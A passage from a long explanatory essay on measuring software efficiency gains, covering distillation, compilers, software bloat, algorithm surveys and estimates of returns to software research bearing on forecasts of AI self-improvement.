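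Gundlach argues against attributing most of the progress to better data. Karpathy matched GPT-2's results on one benchmark, HellaSwag, with about a third as many tokens for the largest model and a tenth as many for the smallest. But GPT-2 went through the same small text collection many times, while Karpathy's models saw new text throughout and used a better balance between model size and amount of text. Gundlach suspects that, for data sets of equal size, better text accounted for only a factor of 2 to 4. The rest came from using data better, which one could reasonably call an improvement in method.

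The speedrun also shows that large gains are possible without better data, although some of those gains came from tuning for one small model. Epoch AI's Anson Ho raises another objection, that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or other models' outputs and still found very fast progress. Ho still credits better data with most of the gains.

Good data can be expensive, and training compute does not include that expense. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at about $1 billion each. If a developer halves its training compute by paying experts to write examples, the efficiency ratio is 2 even if the examples cost more than the compute they saved.

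### The cost of the larger model

Distilling a small model from a larger one can produce very high ratios, because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and used 3% as much training compute.

If BERT took 100 units of compute to train and DistilBERT took 3, the ratio is about 33, ignoring the small loss in capability. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. If BERT's compute is included, DistilBERT took 103 units and the ratio is 0.97. If developers distil 50 similar models from BERT, each one takes 3 units plus a 2-unit share of BERT's compute, and the ratio is 20.

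The figure of 33 is right for a developer who already has access to the large model, but wrong as an estimate of how much compute the first developer to reach a capability could have saved. This matters most for estimates that track the model needing the least compute to reach a fixed benchmark score, because a distilled model can set the trend even though another developer did most of the training.

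### Training cost and the cost of use

A developer can often make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training. Suppose two models are equally good:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Operations to train | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Operations per token in use | 200 billion | 40 billion |

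If the small model replaces the large one, the efficiency ratio is 0.5 for training and 5 for use. The savings in use make up for the extra training once the model has processed 7.5 trillion tokens, so developers of heavily used models have good reason to make this trade. Patel and Han say that leading models may train on up to 100 times as much text as would be best if only training compute mattered.

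*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimated how quickly the cost of using models has fallen. It multiplied the number of tokens each model needed for a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The number of tokens matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which can make a model expensive to use even if its tokens are cheap.

The data run from April 2024 to late 2025 and include 93 models tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The study estimated how the price of a given score changed over time, using the models with the best combinations of score and price. On science and mathematics tests, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The result for software engineering was similar, but it was based on only 19 models and was consistent with no progress.

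Prices can fall because of competition or cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. To reduce the effect of competition, *The Price of Progress* looks separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so providers have little room for high margins. Dividing the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices leaves an improvement of about threefold a year for algorithms. This figure still includes any drop in providers' margins, as well as gains from better training data and distillation.

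The average also combines very different rates at different performance levels. The price of achieving the highest GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation or mixtures of experts may have helped the more capable models most. The total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

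The threefold rate is close to common estimates for training efficiency, but the match is weak evidence that either is right. Byrnes thinks the fall in the cost of use is real and comes mainly from distilling ever better large models into small ones. In that case, the price of a given level of performance can fall by two-thirds each year even if training the best models becomes no more efficient.

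## When the ratio shows little or no gain

An efficiency ratio of 1 or lower does not necessarily mean that the developers achieved nothing between the two versions. The best-known argument to the contrary concerns compilers, which translate the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. An optimising compiler also rearranges the instructions so that the program runs faster but gives the same results.

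### Proebsting's law

In 1998, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting argued that advances in compilers double the speed of programs only every 18 years. He proposed compiling a program with and without optimisation, then dividing the unoptimised running time by the optimised one. If the ratio is 4 and researchers have worked on optimisation for 36 years, running time has halved every 36 / log2 4 = 18 years on average. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on making programmers more productive.

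The 4 and the 36 were assumptions, chosen to give a number that echoes the 18 months often quoted for Moore's law. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the test on a 600 MHz workstation with two standard collections of programs:

| Type of program | Programs | Average ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, mostly integer arithmetic | 8 | 3.3 | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| Scientific programs, mostly floating-point arithmetic | 9 | 8.1 | 3.5 to 17.3 |

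Scott counted 45 years of research, starting in 1955, and calculated that compilers had made the ordinary programs about 2.8% faster per year and the scientific ones about 4.9%. Scott estimated that hardware improved by 60% a year. For the ordinary programs, the ratio of 3.3 means that running time halved about every 26 years, which is even slower than Proebsting had supposed.

Scott's arithmetic mean ratio of 8.1 is probably too high. Two programs with ratios of about 17 pull it up, while the geometric mean is 6.9. Scott also took the optimised results from the computer's manufacturer but compiled the unoptimised scientific programs with the free GNU compiler, so any difference in quality between the two compilers affects the ratio.

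### Comparing actual old and new compilers

Proebsting's test compares two settings of one compiler, and a modern compiler with optimisation switched off may be a poor substitute for an old one. Scott acknowledged that, at that setting, the manufacturer's compiler still improved short sequences of instructions and chose instructions by their estimated cost. These techniques make the ratio too small. Scott replied that they date from the 1950s and 1960s, but compilers of that time may have applied them less well.

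Arseny Kapoulkine compared two real versions of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, one from April 2010 and one from August 2020. Kapoulkine (2022), in *On Proebsting's Law*, used both to compile a library that processes 3D models, and timed the results on the same computer. For three of the library's algorithms, the times in milliseconds were:

| Algorithm | 2010, optimisation off | 2010, on | 2020, off | 2020, on |
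|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cache optimisation | 506 | 175 | 482 | 181 |
| Simplification | 761 | 379 | 741 | 325 |
| Index decompression | 21.3 | 5.1 | 18.9 | 4.6 |

Proebsting's test gives an average ratio of 2.9 for both the 2010 and 2020 compilers, even though the optimised code became about 8% faster over those ten years. The ratio stayed the same because the unoptimised code also became faster, by about 7%.

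Comparing real versions also shows little recent gain. The 2020 compiler's code was on average 13% faster across twelve algorithms. At that rate, running time would take almost 60 years to halve. Under Proebsting's law, the gain would have been about 50%. The newer compiler also took 2.2 times as long to compile the library.

The Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* found a similar pace for the GNU compiler, gcc. It analysed measurements of nine releases from 2003 to 2010, all made on one computer. Standard integer programs became 0.6% faster per release when compiled as 32-bit code and 1.4% faster as 64-bit code. The releases were roughly a year apart, so even at the higher rate, programs would take about 50 years to double in speed.

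Another comparison gives a very different result. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021) timed the programming language Racket and its 2004 predecessor, MzScheme, on a program that draws a fractal:

| Version of the language | Program | Seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Old code | 18.57 | |
| 2021 | Old code | 1.184 | 15.7 |
| 2021 | Code that uses newer features | 0.255 | 73 |
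| 2021 | Newer features and several processor cores | 0.125 | 149 |

On the old code alone, the halving time is 4.3 years. One small program is weak evidence about the language as a whole, but Racket's developers had completely replaced the way it runs programs, which plausibly explains the size of the gain. LLVM was already a modern optimising compiler in 2010, so it had less room to improve.

Old test programs can understate a compiler's progress, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. According to the compiler researcher John Regehr, most compiler work goes into making new code fast, and little into speeding up code from 20 years ago. The newer Racket code would not run on the 2004 version. A ratio that requires both versions to run the same code leaves out gains on code like this, while the figure of 73 includes them along with the work of rewriting the program.

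Better compilers can also save programmers' time. Suppose a programmer can write a calculation in a plain way that takes 30 milliseconds or spend a day tuning it by hand until it takes 10. If a better compiler runs the plain version in 10 milliseconds too, the ratio is 3 on the plain code and 1 on the tuned code, and the programmer no longer needs the day of tuning. Kapoulkine's library was carefully tuned, so the 13% may understate what ordinary programs gained. Scott reports a related reply to Proebsting from the researcher Bill Pugh, who argued that optimisation research is valuable when it lets programmers use convenient language features without slowing down their programs.

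Hardware also complicates the comparison. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) reports the objection that processors eventually take over some of the compilers' optimisations, so hardware gets the credit for them. A reader of the gcc analysis objected that every release had to produce code for the Pentium 4, an old processor, so newer releases could not use newer instructions. As with the SAT solvers, standardising on old hardware can hide improvements designed for later machines.

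### Software that gets slower

Many everyday programs have become slower on the same hardware. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that a text editor had once needed only 8,000 bytes of memory but now needed 100 times as much. He also quoted a half-joking law, which he attributed to his colleague Reiser, that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster."

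Wirth's figures are for memory, but others later measured speed. *Benchmarking Microsoft Word 95 2007* (2008) timed six versions of the word processor in 4,500 measurements. Word 2007 took 90% longer to start than Word 2003 when none of its files were in fast memory, a ratio of 0.53. OSnews' *What Intel Giveth, Microsoft Taketh Away* describes a test in which Office 2007 on Windows Vista used more than 12 times as much memory as Office 2000 and almost 3 times as much processing power. The ratios are about 0.08 for memory and about a third for processing power, although the newer operating system accounts for an unknown part of both.

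These results do not support Reiser's law. If processors doubled in speed every two years, they became about 11 times faster in the seven years between the two versions of Office. Software that needed three times as much processing would still have run almost four times faster on a new computer.

It is harder to say whether the task had stayed the same. Wirth thought it had, since an editor still inserts, deletes and moves text. He considered windows and icons merely "nice to have". As evidence that software could be much smaller, he pointed to Oberon, an operating system he and a colleague had built in three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. But the basic system had a text-only interface. Oberon therefore shows that the core tasks did not require megabytes, but not how much users valued the rest.

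The calculation should also include programmers' time. Wirth thought time pressure was probably the main cause of bulky software. Suppose making an action a tenth of a second faster costs €10,000 in programmers' wages, and each user performs it 20 times a day. If an hour of a user's time is worth €30, a company with 1,000 users recovers the money after 600 working days, so it may reasonably leave the program slow. With 100,000 users, it takes six days. But a vendor that sells the program pays the wages while its customers do the waiting, so it may leave the program slow even when the time saved would be worth more than the wages.

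### What made Linux slower

In *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations* (2019), Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues ran 36 versions of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, on the same server. They timed basic operations, such as reading a file or sending a message, and found that 75% had become slower over the seven years the versions covered. They traced most of the slowdown to eleven changes: four security measures, four new features and three configuration problems.

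Ren and colleagues then switched off all eleven changes. Three widely used server programs, Redis, Apache and Nginx, ran up to 56%, 33% and 34% faster, respectively. The kernel had therefore slowed because developers added functions and protections, not because they had become worse at writing fast code. Users who did not need these additions could switch them off to regain the speed.

However, some of the lost speed brought no benefit. One configuration mistake slowed the tests by 50% on average and persisted for five versions. Some of the slowdown from security measures was also avoidable. Protection against Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions come next, made an operation called select 68% slower. Ren and colleagues rewrote a few lines of code and cut the slowdown to 5.7% while keeping the protection.

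A slower new version is not necessarily safer, because additional code can also make software less safe. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (ds9a.nl, 2024) describes a product from the security company Barracuda that used a third-party library to scan spreadsheets. The library would run code hidden in the files, which gave attackers a way in.

The effect on users also depends on how much they use the slower part. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, Redis, a database, spent 41% of its time in the kernel, while the data-processing system Spark spent 3%. If every kernel operation took twice as long, the Redis job would take 41% longer and the Spark job only 3% longer.

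### Algorithms that barely improve

Solvers, chess engines and compilers are individual cases. A broader sample comes from Sherry and Thompson's survey of standard problems, such as sorting a list. The published version, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, covers 113 such problems from 57 textbooks. Just under half showed little or no improvement. The results depend strongly on the size of the problem:

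| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Share that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson suggest several reasons why half of the problems showed little or no gain. Researchers may have paid these problems little attention, the methods may already be as good as mathematically possible, or the problems may still be too hard to solve at these sizes.

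The survey's measure also shows no progress on some problems where algorithms have improved, because it treats an improvement as zero if both the old and the new algorithm would take impossibly long in the worst case. Suppose an old algorithm needs 2^n steps for n items and a new one needs 1.5^n. At a billion steps per second, the time for 50 items falls from 13 days to less than a second. With a million items, both would take impossibly long, so the measure shows no gain.

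SAT solving has made progress that a worst-case measure doesn't show. For formulas with n variables and no limit on clause length, every known algorithm takes about 2^n steps in the worst case, and nobody has lowered the base of 2 even slightly. But in the experiment by Fichte and colleagues, new solvers clearly beat old ones even on the 1999 computer. Real problems are rarely the worst case, and solver developers have learned to exploit that.

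Other problems have stopped improving because they have reached a limit. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier study's finding that about half of these standard problems already have algorithms whose worst-case growth nobody can improve on. This may not be the same half that improved little. One problem that has reached its limit is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, the steps needed for a list of n numbers fell from n³ to n, a factor of a trillion for a million numbers. Progress then stopped because any correct algorithm has to read all n numbers.

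Researchers might also have moved on to approximate algorithms, which guarantee an answer within a certain distance of the best one. Finding the shortest round trip through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate algorithms, along with savings in memory and gains from spreading work over several processors.

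But Li and colleagues examined 118 standard problems and found that approximation had brought significant improvements for only about 20%. When they converted the improvements into yearly rates for particular problem sizes, 85 to 90% of the problems had no noticeable speedup. They found no approximate algorithms for 60 problems. Some of these are yes-or-no questions, where a slightly wrong answer makes little sense, and others had attracted too little interest. Approximation therefore explains only a small part of the half of problems that show little or no gain.

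### A breakthrough worth less than 2%

An advance can be important to researchers and still make almost no difference to the ratio. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) proved that about n^1.9992 steps are enough.

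If both algorithms had the same constant factors, the efficiency ratio would be n² divided by n^1.9992, or n^0.0008. For a billion numbers this is 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. The ratio would reach 2 only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the new algorithm's constant factors "enormous", so it would probably be much slower than the textbook method on any list that fits in a computer.

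Earlier improvements to 3SUM would show larger gains by this measure. Researchers had reduced the number of steps by factors that grow with the logarithm of n. A factor of log2 n, for example, is about 30 for a billion numbers. The new factor, n^0.0008, exceeds log2 n only when n has more than 5,000 digits.

Researchers nevertheless regarded the exponent of 2 as the real barrier. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower it, and they had built a large body of theory on this assumption. When they proved that a faster algorithm for another problem would also give a faster one for 3SUM, they took this as evidence that the other problem was hard. The new result refutes the hypothesis and a similar one about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

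Some problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so the discovery gives them faster algorithms too. Others, such as checking whether any three of n points lie on a straight line, are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM. Nobody yet knows a faster way to do that check, but the discovery removed the main reason for thinking it impossible.

Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. They expect further improvements to the exponents, partly because some of the steps that connect the problems lose much of the saving. It is uncertain whether the method will ever be useful in practice. For example, as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, neither a 1990 algorithm for multiplying matrices nor its successors had a working implementation three decades later. Such cases seem to be exceptions, since including the constant factors made almost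 no difference to the measured improvement for the 65% of problems where they could reconstruct the number of steps.

For someone with a billion numbers to check, a ratio of 1 or less correctly describes the 3SUM result, but it doesn't measure how much researchers learned.

### Telling the explanations apart

A flat ratio has at least five possible explanations, which call for different evidence:

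| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Stagnation | Researchers keep trying, better methods are possible, and the ratio stays near 1 on new tasks and at other sizes |
| A ceiling | A proof that no method can do much better, or a result close to a known limit |
| Effort moved elsewhere | Fewer people work on the task, while a related task or another resource shows large gains |
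| Gains taken as quality | The new version speeds up when someone switches off added features or protections |
| A badly chosen reference | The ratio changes greatly with another old version, test program or problem size |

Changing the reference is often the easiest test. For the mixture-of-experts language models discussed earlier, that change alone raised measured progress from 0% to 63% a year.

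For gcc, The Shape of Code considers several explanations. Developers may have already tuned the compiler to the standard test programs and turned to other kinds of code, or there may have been no major improvements left to make. Compiling recently written programs for a recent processor would help to decide between these. If newer releases do much better on that test, developers had turned to other code; otherwise, it is more likely that gcc had reached a limit or stagnated. The usual setting may also hide progress, since it switched on only 91 of gcc's 174 optimisations. Other researchers had gained up to 13% by choosing a separate combination of optimisations for each program.

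Researchers may leave a problem because progress has stopped, or their leaving may be what stops it, and timing can help to show which. In the 1970s, researchers found better algorithms for 34% of the problems known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Li and colleagues report that progress on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s and that work on approximation is still growing. This fits researchers shifting their effort, but Sherry and Thompson point out that slower progress may have pushed them towards approximation. Yearly counts of papers and researchers for each problem could show whether the slowdown or the shift came first.

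A ceiling and stagnation are the hardest to tell apart, because both can look like decades of failed attempts. Before October 2026, 3SUM seemed to have reached its ceiling. Mathematicians had proved that algorithms that only compare simple sums of up to three of the numbers need about n² steps. The new algorithm uses matrix multiplication, so the proof does not apply to it.

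## From better software to more productive research

An efficiency ratio measures how much software has improved, but people often take it as a measure of researchers' productivity too. A program may need a tenth of the computing it needed five years ago because its developers were better or because there were ten times as many of them. The difference matters for forecasts of automated AI research, which depend on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

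### Efficiency that doubles while research productivity halves

Research productivity is the growth in efficiency divided by the research effort behind it. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year, and so does the number of people working on it:

| Year | Researchers | Efficiency at the end of the year (start = 1) | Doublings per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 0.5 |
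| 3 | 400 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 800 | 16 | 0.125 |

After four years the program is 16 times as efficient, and progress never slowed. But every 100 researchers achieved a full doubling in the first year and only an eighth of a doubling in the fourth, because the team grew. If the team had made the same progress with 100 people throughout, research productivity would not have fallen, and the efficiency ratio would still be 16.

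The fall also depends on measuring growth proportionally. In absolute terms, efficiency rose by 1 unit in the first year and by 8 in the fourth, so every 100 researchers added one unit each year. Growth is usually measured proportionally because a doubling halves the resources a task needs, whenever it happens.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied this idea to the US economy and to several industries. They treated economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, and found that research productivity had fallen sharply while the number of researchers rose. In their best-known example, Moore's law, keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in that field had fallen about 18-fold.

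Machine learning shows a similar pattern. The newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, which measured effort by the number of people publishing on a topic and progress by benchmark results. More people published, but the rate of progress did not visibly increase, so the rate per author fell.

### The dispute over measuring effort

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers in the whole economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This method treats a graduate of 1949 as equivalent to one of 2015. It also assumes that an additional researcher is as productive as the average one, which may be wrong if companies hire the best people first.

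It can also be unclear whose work to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of chess engines, where progress might depend on the few people who write the leading programs or on everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts near zero, which makes research productivity appear to fall faster. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs lowered the price of light, but Bloom and colleagues gave up on measuring research productivity for it because they could not construct a measure of all the relevant research.

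Equipment is another input. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) uses US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate how easily research labour and research equipment can replace each other. It finds an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. Any value below 1 means the two are complements, so if the equipment stays fixed, extra researchers eventually add very little. A count of researchers alone therefore misses part of the effort. In AI, the most important equipment is the computing used for experiments.

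Erdil and colleagues tested whether the data of Bloom and colleagues show that research effort affects productivity at all. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%. Both series rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, the 66 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of research getting harder. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

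It is hard to believe that research contributes nothing to productivity, so the result probably reflects the data more than the effect of research. Growth per researcher still fell on this measure, but that could be because ideas became harder to find or because Bloom and colleagues counted many people whose work had little to do with productivity growth.

### The returns to software research

Forecasters use the returns to software research, written r, to judge whether automated research would speed up or slow down, because falling research productivity is consistent with either. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. After three doublings, efficiency has risen 2.8-fold if r is 0.5, 8-fold if r is 1 and 64-fold if r is 2.

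In the example of the growing team, r is 1. If effort has always doubled every year, cumulative effort also doubles every year, and so does efficiency. Research productivity can therefore halve every year without r being low.

Economists usually derive r from an equation for the growth rate of efficiency, A, given research effort, E:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The exponent β describes how quickly further progress gets harder as the software improves. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant, and r is λ divided by β. If λ is 1, the solution for A is eventually proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, which matches the definition of r in terms of doublings.

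### Why an r above 1 could make progress accelerate

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software increases the research effort itself. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why the outcome then depends on whether r is above 1. With λ equal to 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.
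2. Doubling efficiency again takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous doubling did.
3. The AI researchers supply effort twice as fast as before, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the previous one.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
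| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Nothing can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop applying before then, but it doesn't show when. Forecasters call this kind of acceleration a software intelligence explosion or a software singularity.

The argument depends on how much research AI systems can do per unit of compute, but most published ratios for AI measure training efficiency. More efficient training does not by itself let more copies of a model run, although developers can use it to train a more capable model with the same compute.

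The argument is cautious in assuming a fixed stock of computers, since a company that kept buying chips would gain research effort faster. But it also assumes that thinking is the only input to research. If researchers also need experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources these require, doubling the number of AI researchers will less than double the effective research effort. The complementarity that Growiec and colleagues found between labour and equipment suggests that this could matter a great deal. However, their estimate comes from patents across the US economy, and an AI laboratory with thousands of times more researchers per computer would be far outside their data.

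### Estimates from chess and other software

The best data on r come from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day on proposed changes, and efficiency by converting rating gains into the extra computing that would have had the same effect. Fitting the growth equation to 255 observations between 2013 and 2024 gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to rule out a value of 1 or more.

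A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish that is 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the better estimate. This method breaks down for a team that never changes in size. The team's effort grows by 0% a year, so any progress would give an infinite r, even though its cumulative effort keeps rising.

Converting rating points to computing adds uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include. Erdil and colleagues counted every 99 points as one doubling of efficiency. In the matches described earlier, a doubling corresponded to about 126 points between Stockfish 3 and 13, and to about 64 between Stockfish 14 and 17 in short games. Applying these conversions to the whole period would change r to roughly 0.65 or 1.3, respectively, so the choice of conversion alone can move the estimate from below 1 to above it.

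The number of daily tests is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it leaves out the time programmers spend thinking. Developers may test more when they have a promising idea, in which case progress would increase effort as well as result from it.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and the number of people publishing on the subject. They started from very wide assumptions, with a 90% range for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated them on that single rate:

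| Field | r | 90% interval | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (training) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of experience needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.51 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it has the weakest basis. Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the two-year doubling of Moore's law to infer a two-year doubling for solvers. Nobody measured the solver rate, since Fichte and colleagues' experiment only counted solved problems.

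Real data from computer vision show the same pattern as the growing team. Efficiency doubled every nine months, and dividing its growth rate by that of the number of authors gave an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If efficiency grew steadily, research productivity nearly halved every year, even though r was probably above 1. The number of authors grew so fast partly because Erdil and colleagues counted only papers on both computer vision and deep learning, which had few authors in 2012. Counting everyone in computer vision would probably have given slower growth in effort and a higher r.

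For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from the same data. Software research therefore seems to have higher returns than research in general, but it is unclear from the evidence whether its r is above 1.

### How measured rates change the forecast

Because r compares growth in efficiency with growth in effort, a faster measured rate of software progress raises it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports an objection by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that estimates of r for AI had relied on a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, which is probably too low. Ho's own best guess is tenfold. But if part of the gain comes from larger training runs, crediting all of it to research makes r too high. Suppose research effort triples every year:

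| Assumption | Yearly gain due to research | r |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows threefold | 3 | 1.0 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold | 10 | 2.1 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, including a factor of 4 from larger training runs | 2.5 | 0.83 |

In the table, r is a ratio of logarithmic growth rates, so going from threefold to tenfold roughly doubles it. Ho expects the correction to raise r several-fold, which seems too much unless effort grew more slowly than forecasters assumed. Ho also notes that progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training. If so, a tenfold rate from recent years would have to be compared with the growth of effort in those years.

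It is uncertain how much to subtract for larger training runs, because the evidence on scale-dependent improvements comes mostly from very small experiments. Rates measured at a fixed level of performance don't need this correction. According to Ho, existing models of a software intelligence explosion either treat research effort as the only source of progress or also include the compute used for experiments. He knows of none that accounts for gains from larger training runs.

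Ho thinks compute will probably be a serious bottleneck. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very valuable with larger models. Josephson estimates that improvements that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. On this view, the pace of self-improvement depends on how easily AI systems can find more such improvements.

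The reply is that past researchers may have relied on growing compute because it was available. Automated researchers might find methods that get much more out of the same training budget, or combine many small gains that work at any scale. They might also improve the training data, or the simulated tasks that models practise on, without needing larger runs. DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer had limited access to advanced chips, offers some support. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson points out that the most important methods behind it work best at large scale.

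Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already. This argument is reasonable for researchers of human ability and numbers, but weaker for AI systems that surpass them. Ho accepts that the compute bottleneck might be overcome, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%.

A freeze on hardware would also leave today's computers in place, so automated researchers could still find and test any method that works at the current scale. They would lose only the gains that come from larger scale. The compute argument is therefore a better reason to expect that an acceleration would fade than that it would never start.

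### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in eight research tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed each experiment and interpreted the result. The same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every test. Each attempt had a budget of up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt at each task as the reference.

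Their "compute multiplier" is an efficiency ratio that compares the model with a human expert instead of an old version. It is the GPU time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning that the experts needed under three hours to match what it achieved in 40.

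Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. The two can grow at different rates because the multiplier compares how long each attempt took to reach the lower of the two final scores. A model that matches the expert's 40-hour result after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2 whether it then stops improving or goes on to triple the expert's score. Recent models therefore reach a given result much faster, while the quality of their best results has grown more slowly.

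The GPU-time budget excludes the cost of running the model and the expert's salary. Including them increases the models' advantage, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and one by a human expert cost $9,123.

This is direct evidence that AI can be more productive than experts per hour of experimental computing, on problems chosen by someone else. The tasks come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score. The models also had weaknesses as experimenters. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely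 repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most adjusted or combined published methods. None of the human submissions contained a new component either, so this result is little help in comparing models with people. Of the human submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. A 40-hour task cannot show whether adjusting and combining existing methods can sustain progress for long, which is the more important question.

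The simple argument about r assumes that better software only increases the number of AI researchers. If it also makes them better at choosing experiments, the same experimental computing produces more progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that choosing better experiments and problems would be enough for self-accelerating progress from 51% to 88%.

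Jaffe and Sherburn also applied the new trend to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had estimated that AI's effect on research was too small for progress to sustain itself. Progress would now sustain itself under most of that paper's assumptions if AI ran the whole laboratory, but under at most half of the range if a third of research spending still went to human researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal does not test, improves just as fast.

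### Measurements inside AI companies

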